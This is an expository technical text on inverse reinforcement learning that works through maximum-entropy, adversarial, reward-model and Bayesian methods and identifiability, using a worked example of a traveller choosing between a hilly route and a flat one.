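Suppose a traveller chooses between a hilly route and a flat one that are otherwise identical, and takes the hilly route on 25% of trips. If the reward function gives hills a negative weight, it is optimal to always take the flat route, and if the weight is positive, it is optimal to always take the hilly one. Only a weight of zero makes the traveller's mixture optimal, but it makes every other mixture optimal too. A margin method looks for a reward function under which the traveller's behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives, so it cannot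 find one here.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this situation is common. People make mistakes, and a model may also leave out something that affects their choices. For example, the traveller might take the hilly route only when the flat one floods.

Feature matching can match the traveller's feature counts by choosing the flat-route policy with 75% probability. But with more routes, many mixtures of policies can give the same feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues objected that the 2004 method has no principle for choosing between them.

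### The maximum-entropy solution

Their own method keeps the requirement to match features. If P(path) is the probability the model gives to a path, f(path) is the path's feature counts and f_obs is the average counts in the demonstrations, then

Σ P(path) × f(path) = f_obs

Among all the distributions that satisfy this constraint, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, H = −Σ P(path) log P(path), which measures how evenly the probability is spread. A less even distribution would favour some paths over others without support from the feature counts.

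The standard way to solve a problem like this is to add each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier. With a list of multipliers w for the features, and one more, c, to make the probabilities add up to 1, the expression to maximise is

H + w · (Σ P(path) f(path) − f_obs) + c × (Σ P(path) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(path) to zero gives −log P(path) − 1 + w · f(path) + c = 0. Rearranging this gives

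P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(w · f(path)) over all paths

This is a softmax, the same formula as Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1, applied to whole paths. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the multipliers can be read as the weights of a reward function. Bayesian goal inference assumes Boltzmann choice, whereas here it follows from matching the features and assuming as little else as possible. But the derivation concerns how to describe data cautiously, and gives no psychological reason to think that people choose this way.

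The weights still need values. The average log-probability of the demonstrated paths is w · f_obs − log Z, and its gradient with respect to w is

f_obs − Σ P(path) f(path)

The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the counts expected under the model. If the demonstrations contain more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up. When the gradient reaches zero, the two sets of counts match, as the original constraint required. If actions have predictable effects, every local maximum of the log-probability is also a global maximum, so following the gradient leads to the best fit.

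### A one-feature example

The traveller's problem has one feature, which is −1 for the hilly route and 0 for the flat one, so its weight w is the amount by which the hills lower the reward. The model predicts that the traveller will take the hilly route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(w)).

With w = 0, the model predicts the hilly route on 50% of trips. The observed average of the feature is −0.25 and the expected average is −0.50, so the gradient is +0.25 and the weight rises. If each update adds four times the gradient, the first few rounds are:

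| Round | Weight on hills | Predicted share of hilly trips | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 26.9% | 0.019 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 25.4% | 0.004 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 25.1% | 0.001 |

The weight settles at ln 3, or about 1.10, because the traveller takes the flat route three times as often as the hilly one and exp(1.10) is about 3. It measures how much the traveller dislikes the hills relative to the randomness in their choices. It is a point estimate, so it is the same whether the traveller took the hilly route on 1 trip out of 4 or on 1,000 out of 4,000. Bayesian IRL would distinguish the two cases by returning a posterior distribution over the weight.

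With only two routes, the 25% determines the whole distribution, so maximizing entropy changes nothing. If we add a second flat route and the traveller still takes the hilly one on 25% of trips, feature matching alone allows any split of the remaining 75% between the flat routes. Maximum entropy gives each flat route 37.5%, and the weight on hills falls to ln 1.5, about 0.41. The inferred weight therefore depends on which routes the model includes as well as on what the traveller did.

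### Solving for the policy, the visits and the weights

The number of paths through a road network grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impossible. The algorithm avoids this by working one state at a time, and repeats three steps:

1. **Solve for the policy.** Using the current weights, work backwards from the end of the task to find the probability of each action in each state.
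2. **Compute the expected visits.** Starting from the initial state, follow those probabilities forwards to find how often the model expects each state to occur, and add up the features.
3. **Update the weights.** Add a multiple of the observed counts minus the expected counts.

The loop ends when the weights stop changing. In its general form, the first step uses these equations:

Q_soft(s, a) = w · f(s, a) + γ × (expected V_soft of the next state)

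V_soft(s) = log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, b)), where the sum runs over every available action b

P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

A soft Q-value, unlike an ordinary Q-value, is calculated on the assumption that the person will keep choosing with some randomness after the current step. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes between two places. One route has its own road from the start, while the other two share a road at first and then split. Boltzmann choice with ordinary Q-values gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, because the two options at each fork are equally good. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

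Giving equally good routes equal probabilities seems reasonable, but those probabilities depend on what counts as a separate route. If the two routes that share a road differ only in which side of a small park they pass, a real driver might well treat them as one.

In environments that involve chance, the 2008 method is also biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, because it maximises the entropy of whole paths, which includes randomness from the environment. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices, given what the person knew at each step. They also proved that the corrected model has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log loss, when the observer knows only the feature averages and how the environment behaves.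 The soft equations above come from this model.

### Early tests on taxis and helicopters

The 2008 experiment used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The model of the road network had more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 22 features, such as the type of road and the sharpness of each turn. All the trips shared one set of weights, although their destinations differed.

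The maximum-entropy model was given the start and end of 7,403 new trips, and its most likely routes matched 78.8% of the distance the drivers travelled. Boltzmann choice with ordinary Q-values matched 77.3%, and a margin method from 2006 matched 75.3%. Predicting the fastest route matched 72.4%, so most of a taxi driver's route was predictable without IRL. Ziebart and colleagues believed this was the largest IRL problem studied up to that time, measured by amount of data. Google Maps has since used IRL on a far larger scale.

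The same model can infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. Once the weights are known, the model gives the probability of the partial route for each possible destination. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with a prior over destinations to give the probability of each destination. IRL supplies the preferences, and Bayesian goal inference uses them to infer the destination.

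In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues simulated a helicopter hover task and added noise to the controls to produce five flawed demonstrations. The margin method learned a poor controller because no cost function had an optimal trajectory with the same features as the demonstrations. The maximum-entropy method's controller was always at least as good as the demonstrations, and often better.

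A controller can outperform its teacher because the method treats some of the teacher's behaviour as random, and planning with the inferred reward leaves that randomness out. With a weight of 1.10 on hills, a planner takes the traveller's flat route every time. This is an improvement if the hilly trips were mistakes, but if the traveller took them on clear days for the view, the planner has removed something the traveller wanted.

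### Replacing hand-made features with networks

All of these methods need a person to choose the features. They also need known transition probabilities and, in the basic version, few enough states to list and work through. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, relaxed these requirements so that IRL could work on robot control with continuous movement. Rawat and Rust identify three changes it made.

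The first is that a neural network computes the reward directly from the state and action, so the features no longer have to come from a person. The learning rule stays much the same. If r(path) is the network's total reward for a path, the gradient for the network's parameters is

(average gradient of r over the demonstrated paths) − (average gradient of r over the paths the model expects)

When the reward is a weighted sum, the gradient of r is just the feature counts, and this becomes the earlier rule.

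The second change is to estimate the model's predicted paths from samples, because there are now too many paths to calculate exactly. Guided cost learning samples paths from a policy and uses importance sampling to correct for any difference between that policy and the one the current reward implies. Suppose the current weight on hills is 1, so the model predicts that 27% of trips will be hilly, but the sampling policy takes the hilly route half the time. Each hilly sample then counts as 0.27 / 0.50 = 0.54 of a trip, and each flat one as 0.73 / 0.50 = 1.46 trips.

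The algorithm improves the policy only a little between reward updates, because solving the whole reinforcement learning problem each time would take too much computation. The importance weights make up for some of the policy's shortcomings.

### Using a discriminator

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in the same year, does not use an explicit reward function. It trains a policy and a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrator rather than the policy. The policy learns by trial and error to produce behaviour that the discriminator scores highly, while the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest behaviour. GAIL needs samples of behaviour but no transition probabilities, so it does not require a model of the environment for planning.

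An earlier form of this idea appears in the 2004 algorithm. Abbeel and Ng noted that their margin step is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to separate the demonstrator's feature expectations from those of the policies found so far.

It is tempting to read the discriminator's score as the demonstrator's reward, since the policy trains on it as if it were one. But Rawat and Rust give the score of an ideal discriminator as

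D(s, a) = d_demo(s, a) / (d_demo(s, a) + d_policy(s, a))

where each d is the discounted frequency with which the demonstrator or the policy visits that state and takes that action. For the traveller who takes the hilly route on 25% of trips, the scores depend on what the policy is doing at the time:

| Policy's share of hilly trips | Score for the hilly route | Score for the flat route |
|---|---|---|
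| 50% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The traveller's preferences are the same in all three rows, but the scores differ because they are corrections to the current policy. When the policy takes too many hilly trips, the flat route scores higher, and when it takes too few, the hilly route does. Once the policy matches the traveller, both routes score 0.50 and the discriminator no longer contains any information about hills.

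The frequencies also depend on how the environment responds to actions, so a score learned in one environment may be misleading in another. A later method, adversarial IRL, restructures the discriminator to extract a reward that can carry over to new environments.

### Reward models and human comparisons

Developers often train AI systems with a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score a system's outputs. Typically, people see two outputs and say which is better. The usual assumption about their answers, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

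P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is Boltzmann choice with two options and β = 1, with the score r in place of the Q-value. Training finds the scores that make the recorded judgements most likely, so it inverts a model of choice as IRL does, but from judgements instead of actions. If a person prefers A and the model gave that judgement a probability of 0.6, training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 0.4, the difference between 1 and 0.6.

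Suppose an observer repeatedly asks the traveller which of the two routes is better, instead of watching the trips, and the traveller picks the hilly one 25% of the time. The routes' scores must then differ by ln 3, or about 1.10, the same difference that maximum-entropy IRL inferred from the trips.

Comparisons make the calculation much easier because each one has only two options, and the person has seen both. Maximum-entropy IRL has to account for every path the person could have taken, which is why it needs planning or sampling. Reinforcement learning is then used to train the system to produce outputs that score well.

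People can also judge things they can't do. The Gradient gives the example of a simulated figure learning to run. Anyone can see whether it is running properly, but working out the right sequence of control signals by hand is almost impossible.

Gleave and Toyer also point out that a designer can ask for comparisons about situations the demonstrator never reached, about which demonstrations provide little information. But answering takes more mental effort, whereas people can provide demonstrations with almost no extra effort, as when a car manufacturer learns from the way its customers already drive.

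Neither kind of evidence shows whose preferences the 25% reflects. If the data come from many people, a quarter of them may like hills while the rest avoid hills, and the fitted difference would still be ln 3.

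## What changes when inverse reinforcement learning is made Bayesian?

The traveller takes the hilly route on a quarter of trips, and Bayesian IRL returns a distribution over their weight on hills. Suppose β is 1 and the prior is uniform over weights from −10 to 10. After four trips, the posterior peaks at the maximum-entropy answer of 1.10, but its 95% range is −0.9 to 4.8, and it gives a 12.5% chance that the traveller likes hills. After 4,000 trips, the range is 1.03 to 1.17.

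### Sampling reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Bayes' rule to whole reward functions:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × (the product of P(a | s, R) over the recorded steps)

Each P(a | s, R) is a Boltzmann probability calculated from the optimal Q-values for R. The model assumes that the person is pursuing reward rather than exploring, and that their policy doesn't change over time.

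The prior P(R) can include what a designer already knows. A uniform prior suits someone who knows only the range of possible rewards. If most states probably don't matter, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior concentrates the rewards near zero. For simulated adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, since details such as whether a door is locked make no difference once the player has the treasure. Their method recovered the rewards more accurately with this prior than with a uniform or Gaussian one.

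There is usually no formula for the posterior, so the method draws samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard technique that wanders through the possible answers and spends more time on the probable ones. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Start with a random reward function and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a small change to the rewards.
3. Compute the Q-values under the new rewards. If another action now beats the policy's choice in some state, update the policy.
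4. Accept the change if it makes the posterior probability higher. If it makes the probability lower, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of new to old.
5. Repeat from step 2, and treat the reward functions visited as samples.

In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the samples was closer to the true rewards than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it led to better policies. One simulated demonstrator had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

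### Maximum margin as a most probable answer

A point estimate can be the peak of a posterior, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin answer is the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior, provided that the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. A Laplacian prior makes the probability of a reward r proportional to exp(−|r| / 2σ), where σ sets its width. The logarithm of the posterior is then, apart from a constant,

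(log-probability of the actions) − (sum of |R(s)| over all states) / 2σ

The subtracted term is the penalty on total reward that Ng and Russell used to push most rewards to zero, and a narrower prior makes it larger. The other term corresponds to the margin. Under Boltzmann choice, the log-odds of the person's action over the next best one are β times the gap between the two actions' Q-values, so a larger margin makes the observed behaviour more probable.

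The prior matters most when there is little data. If the prior on the traveller's weight is proportional to exp(−|w|), the most probable weight is exactly 0 after four trips and 1.10 again after 4,000.

Choi and Kim (2011) extended this idea to several other algorithms in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Maximum-entropy IRL, for instance, is the MAP estimate under a uniform prior, which is why the traveller's posterior peaks at 1.10. Each algorithm also needs its own measure of how well a reward function fits the data. Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories corresponds to a uniform prior, with fit measured by how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward. Choosing a point estimate therefore involves assumptions about both the rewards and the fit, even when nobody has stated a prior.

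### Planning costs and label bias

PolicyWalk must compute Q-values for nearly every sample. This is quick in a small grid, where the old policy often needs only a minor update. In a large problem, each new reward function can require a full run of reinforcement learning. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that one run can easily take hours with a neural network, and that sampling would need thousands of runs. As late as 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states.

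Another problem is label bias, a tendency to give more probability to paths with fewer branches. It explains why Boltzmann choice favoured the route with its own road in Ziebart and colleagues' example of three equally good routes. The model normalises probabilities separately at each fork, so the road that the other two routes share gets no extra probability for leading to both.

This affects the inferred rewards too, and which model gets them right depends on how people choose. If a driver takes each of the three routes equally often, Boltzmann choice with β = 1 infers that the separate road is worse by ln 2, or about 0.69. Maximum causal entropy correctly infers no difference, because its soft Q-values count the options further along, as Rawat and Rust explain. But if a driver chooses at random at each fork, maximum causal entropy wrongly infers that the separate road is better by 0.69.

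Label bias comes from the likelihood, so Bayesian IRL can avoid it by using soft Q-values. The planning cost is harder to remove.

### Working back from Q-values to rewards

It takes a lot of computation to find the optimal Q-values for a reward function, because the value of each state depends on the states that follow. Going the other way takes one application of the Bellman equation, the equation that defines Q-values:

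R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q-value available in the next state)

When the person walking to the kitchen is five steps away, going left has a Q-value of −5. The best Q-value one step closer is −4, so with γ = 1 the reward for the step is −5 − (−4) = −1, which is correct. An algorithm can therefore propose Q-values first, use them directly in the Boltzmann likelihood, and then calculate the matching rewards to evaluate them under the prior.

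Chan and van der Schaar used this relationship in a method called AVRIL. They wanted to learn from records of doctors' decisions, where trying out half-trained policies on patients would be unethical. AVRIL uses variational inference instead of sampling, which means it fits a distribution from a simple family as closely as possible to the posterior. One neural network gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and another gives the Q-values. Training penalises the networks if the rewards implied by the Q-values are improbable under the reward distribution.

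AVRIL needs no repeated planning, but it learns only one set of Q-values, even though many sets could explain the same demonstrations. Leaving out this part of the uncertainty makes its range of plausible rewards too narrow, because every reward has to agree with the same Q-values.

In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) kept the uncertainty by sampling whole sets of Q-values. Their method, ValueWalk, also calculates which direction increases the posterior probability, so it can make large moves that are still likely to be accepted. The table shows how many seconds each method takes to produce one effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw. The middle row is PolicyWalk with the same improved sampler.

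| Method | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk, improved sampler | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the smallest grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk gave matching posteriors. With 144 states, ValueWalk was about 320 times faster, and the middle row suggests that both the better sampler and the reversed calculation contributed. ValueWalk also handled three simulated control tasks with continuous states, such as balancing a pole on a cart. It reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, but training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

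### A Gaussian posterior over Q-values

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, has the speed of variational inference and also represents uncertainty about the Q-values. It approximates their posterior with a joint Gaussian distribution. For each state-action pair, a neural network produces a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding (a list of numbers). Pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values.

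The correlations between Q-values are essential for calculating uncertainty about the reward. Adding 100 to the Q-value of every action in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so demonstrations can reveal the differences between Q-values but provide little information about their level. Suppose Q(s, a) and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 10, and γ is 1. The reward is the difference between them, so its standard deviation is 14.1 if they are independent but 1.4 if their correlation is 0.99.

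The largest of several uncertain Q-values does not follow a Gaussian distribution, so QVIRL approximates it with one, using Clark's 1961 formula. The reward is then Gaussian too. To calculate the likelihood, QVIRL averages the Boltzmann probabilities over the possible Q-values, which makes its predictions less confident where the Q-values are uncertain. Training balances fitting the demonstrations against keeping the reward distribution close to the prior.

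Bajgar and colleagues tested the approximation on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps. They used ValueWalk's samples as the reference. A well-calibrated 90% range should contain the true value about 90% of the time. The last row gives the score of the policy that is best for the average inferred reward, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
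|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% range | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% range | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Score of the resulting policy | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

QVIRL's calibration was excellent, but the test conditions were favourable. The true rewards came from the same distribution that QVIRL used as its prior, and QVIRL had the demonstrator's true β. AVRIL was also very sensitive to the weight on its consistency penalty. In a separate test on a nine-square grid, a weight of 0.5 removed almost all the uncertainty, while a weight of 0.1 left the posterior close to the prior.

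In larger problems, the researchers could only compare behaviour. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and on a simulated highway, QVIRL matched the expert with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. The other methods caught up when given 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and 3 on the highway.

QVIRL was also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, using 20 demonstrations of each of two Atari games. The comparison included behavioural cloning, a simple form of imitation learning, and IQ-Learn, which learns a point estimate of the Q-values. The table gives the average game score and the log-likelihood of the expert's actions in new demonstrations. Log-likelihoods closer to zero are better.

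| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn, so the posterior brought no clear gain in game score. It did make the predictions much less overconfident, but they were still poor. For comparison, guessing evenly among each game's six actions would give a log-likelihood of −1.79, if the reported values are averages per action, as their size suggests.

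### Demonstrators with different aims

All of these methods assume that one reward function produced all the demonstrations. If the trips come from travellers with different tastes, the inferred weight may not match any of them. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, build on Choi and Kim's method to sort demonstrations into groups, each with its own reward function. "Nonparametric" means that users don't have to fix the number of groups in advance.

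The prior, called a Dirichlet process, favours large groups but always allows a new one. The algorithm considers one trajectory at a time and assigns it at random, with probabilities proportional to:

- **An existing group:** the number of other trajectories in the group × the probability of this trajectory under the group's reward function
- **A new group:** α × the probability of this trajectory under a newly drawn reward function, where α sets how readily new groups form

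After each round of assignments, the algorithm proposes small changes to each group's reward weights and accepts or rejects them as PolicyWalk does.

For example, suppose 12 travellers are in a group with a weight of 2 on hills and 4 are in a group with a weight of −2, with α equal to 1 and a newly drawn weight of 0. If another traveller takes one trip and chooses the hilly route, the probability that they join the first group is 0.65. If they take three trips and choose the hilly route each time, it is 0.95. A single choice is weak evidence about which group someone belongs to, so the method needs a reasonably long record from each person.

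Katupilla and Lakshminath tested it on a grid of 100 squares containing coloured objects. Half of the 20 demonstrations came from a simulated agent that sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and half from one that did the opposite. After 500 rounds, the algorithm had found two groups and sorted every demonstration correctly. The inferred reward weights were much less accurate. After scaling to length 1, they were an average distance of 1.355 from the true weights, while two unrelated sets would be 1.41 apart.

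With three kinds of agent, the sorting scored only 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the agent that liked blue could only avoid red, and its paths overlapped with those of an agent that liked black. A second grid had all the colours the agents liked, but the score was 0.48 because the paths still overlapped. The method can separate agents only if their different aims lead them to act differently.

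### What the posterior adds to a point estimate

A system that will learn nothing more may not need the full posterior, because Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the average reward function under the posterior.

That policy can still contradict the demonstrations. Choi and Kim describe a row of five states in which the demonstrator always tries to move right, towards a large reward. The best policy for the average reward function instead stays at the left end, where there is a small reward. Under some reward functions in the posterior, moving right was a mistake, and these affect the average. The MAP estimate gives the demonstrator's policy. In Choi and Kim's larger grids, the MAP estimate led to a smaller loss than the average in seven of the eight cases where they could compare the two under the same prior, by between 0.09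 and 2.05. In the eighth, which used a uniform prior, the loss was 1.63 for the MAP estimate and 0.35 for the average.

A full posterior also shows how the rewards of different states depend on one another. In ValueWalk's nine-square grid, the demonstrator heads for an exit with a reward of 10. The demonstrations also fit a slightly negative reward there, since the demonstrator might be hurrying to escape somewhere worse. The posterior includes both possibilities, but the exit's reward is negative only when other squares have negative rewards too. More demonstrations can reduce only some kinds of uncertainty.

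A cautious system can use this information to avoid places it knows little about. In the 8 by 8 grids, Bajgar and colleagues planned for the worst 10% of reward functions in the posterior instead of the average. With ValueWalk's samples, this raised the score in those worst cases from 59.9 to 62.1. With QVIRL, the worst-case score barely changed (49.7 compared with 49.0), and the score under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9. QVIRL's approximation seems less accurate for extreme possibilities than for typical ones.

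The clearest benefit came from active learning, in which the system chooses the situations to be demonstrated. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one demonstration, then chose among 100 possible starting states and received a ten-step demonstration from each one it picked. It learned substantially faster this way than with random choices. In the grids, QVIRL's choices were nearly as useful as ValueWalk's. AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 requests, probably because its overconfident posterior was little help in choosing the next one.

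## Can behaviour alone settle the goal?

After 4,000 trips, the posterior over the traveller's dislike of hills was very narrow, but there was only one weight to learn. Suppose that the flat route also takes 10 minutes longer than the hilly one, and that the traveller still takes it 75% of the time. Then

(weight on the hill) − 10 × (weight per minute) = ln 3, or about 1.10

Weights of 2.10 on the hill and 0.1 per minute fit this exactly, and so do weights of 1.20 on the hill and 0.01 per minute. The traveller may be in a hurry and hate hills, or have plenty of time and dislike hills less. More trips of the same kind can't show which is true, because both explanations predict the same 75%. Their predictions differ only when the flat route gets slower.

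| | Hurried traveller | Unhurried traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per minute | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weight on the hill | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| Share of flat trips if the flat route takes 10 minutes longer | 75% | 75% |
| 20 minutes longer | 52% | 73% |
| 30 minutes longer | 29% | 71% |
| Extra minutes worth spending to avoid the hill | 21 | 120 |

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Here such data would still leave a line of possible weights, so the reward is only partially identifiable. Researchers call the remaining rewards the feasible set. As trips accumulate, a Bayesian posterior will concentrate on this line, but the relative probabilities of points along it will stay the same as in the prior.

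### Rewards that lead to the same choices

The route example is ambiguous because the hill and the 10 minutes always come as a pair. Tasks with several steps have another kind of ambiguity, which remains even if the observer knows exactly how the person acts in every state. Take any function h that gives a number to each state, with 0 for states that end the task, and change the reward to

r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s')] − h(s)

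where E[h(s')] is the expected value of h in the next state. This is reward shaping. The first step of a trajectory adds γh(s₁) − h(s₀) to the total. The second step, after discounting, adds γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁), which cancels part of the first. Once all the cancelling is done, only −h(s₀) remains, and nothing the person does can change that. Every Q-value in a state shifts by the same amount, so the choice probabilities stay as they were.

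For example, suppose the kitchen is five steps to the walker's left, each step has a reward of −1 until the walker gets there, and γ is 1. Let h be minus the distance to the kitchen. The shaped reward for a step to the left is −1 + (−4) − (−5) = 0, and for a step to the right it is −1 + (−6) − (−5) = −2. Someone with this reward dislikes stepping to the right and has no interest in the kitchen. But going left is still better by 2, so its probability remains 0.88.

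Suppose builders block the corridor on the left, so the only way to the kitchen is a long loop that starts to the right. Someone with the original reward would take the loop. A robot planning with the shaped reward would push against the barrier forever, because trying to go left carries no penalty and every step to the right carries a penalty of 2.

An even simpler reward, r(s, a) = log π(a|s), fits any behaviour perfectly. It is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Under the maximum-causal-entropy model, the soft value of each state is then the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. Future states therefore add nothing to the soft Q-values, which equal log π(a|s), and the softmax returns the original policy. Boltzmann choice with ordinary Q-values and β = 1 also returns the original policy if the log-probability of the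 most likely action in each state is subtracted from the reward. In the corridor, this subtraction gives 0 for left and −2 for right, which is the shaped reward again. Rawat and Rust point out that log π(a|s) is a shaped version of the true reward, with the value function as h. This reward contains no more information than the policy, so a perfect fit is no evidence that an algorithm has found what the person wants.

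*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that an observer can choose any value function, and exactly one reward function will then produce both that value function and the observed policy. With 10 states and 2 actions, for example, there are 20 rewards to find, but the policy provides only 10 independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each state. The ambiguity arises because a choice reflects the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of where it leads, and the policy alone doesn't separate the two.

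### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that ambiguity is a problem only if it changes the result someone needs. Data are good enough for a purpose if all the rewards that fit them lead to the same result for that purpose.

A navigation app that picks the better route for the traveller needs the right pair of weights only when the flat route takes between 21 minutes and two hours longer. Below that range the flat route is better under both pairs, and above it the hilly route is. A city planner forecasting traffic needs the right pair even at 20 minutes, where the predicted shares are already 52% under one pair and 73% under the other.

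Some predictions about new situations also hold whichever reward is correct. If one route has two hills and the other takes 20 minutes longer, both pairs of weights give a 90% chance that the traveller will avoid the hills, because the new choice doubles both the hills and the extra time in the old one. Rawat and Rust cite work in economics identifying classes of predictions that hold for every reward in the feasible set.

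How much shaping matters also depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system that only has to imitate someone doesn't need their true preferences, as long as the inferred ones help it imitate. A system meant to understand what the person wants does need them. A shaped reward is harmless for planning in the corridor where the observer learned it.

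Skalse and colleagues also worked out what different kinds of data leave open. For rewards that depend on the state and the action, their results are roughly as follows:

| Data, in unlimited amounts | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal choices in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational choices in every state, with β known | Shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping in which h is the same for every starting state, and rewards in places nobody can reach |
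| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for events that can't happen |

Noise in a walker's choices makes the data more informative. A walker who never makes a mistake shows that left is better than right, but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational walker goes the wrong way more often when the difference is small, so the frequency of mistakes measures the difference. This works only if people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise don't reveal the size of the difference.

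Comparisons of short stretches can rule out shaping because they separate a step from its consequences. If every step has a reward of −1, the walker should be indifferent between a single step left and a single step right. If they instead dislike stepping right, they should prefer the step left 88% of the time. But a person would probably find it hard to judge a step without thinking about where it leads, and an answer that takes the destination into account is again evidence about Q-values.

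The ambiguity gets worse if the reward can also depend on what happens after the action. Suppose a commuter takes a bus that is early half the time. A reward of 10 for an early bus and 0 for a late one averages 5, and so does the reverse, so the commuter's choices can't distinguish the two. In a town where the bus is early 90% of the time, the averages are 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities differ in a new environment, then for any value, some reward function fits the old behaviour and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. No amount of data from the first environment can then guarantee good behaviour in the second.

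### Restricting the reward

One way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that the reward of one action, which economists call an anchor action, is already known in every state. This supplies the one number per state that was missing. For example, an observer who knows that a step to the right has a reward of −1 can reject the reward function that gives it −2.

Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and colleagues (2026) used an anchor to study readers of serialised fiction. After each episode a reader either continues or leaves, and the researchers set the reward for leaving to zero. This let them separate the enjoyment of an episode from the wish to find out what happens next, and compare ways of charging for episodes.

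A wrong anchor is dangerous because it doesn't worsen the fit. If stopping at a cliffhanger is unpleasant, treating it as neutral will make the next episode look more enjoyable than it is. The model will still match every choice in the data, but its predictions for new situations may be less accurate.

Adversarial IRL restricts the reward in a different way. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contest between a policy and a discriminator from GAIL, but built the discriminator from a function f:

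D(s, a, s') = exp(f(s, a, s')) / (exp(f(s, a, s')) + π(a|s))

When training succeeds, the policy matches the demonstrator and D is ½ everywhere. That makes f equal to log π(a|s), the reward that fits any behaviour. To get something more useful out of it, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The network g is the reward, and its only input is the current state. The other two terms have the form of shaping, so h can account for the part of f that reflects the value of future states. After training, the designer keeps g and discards h.

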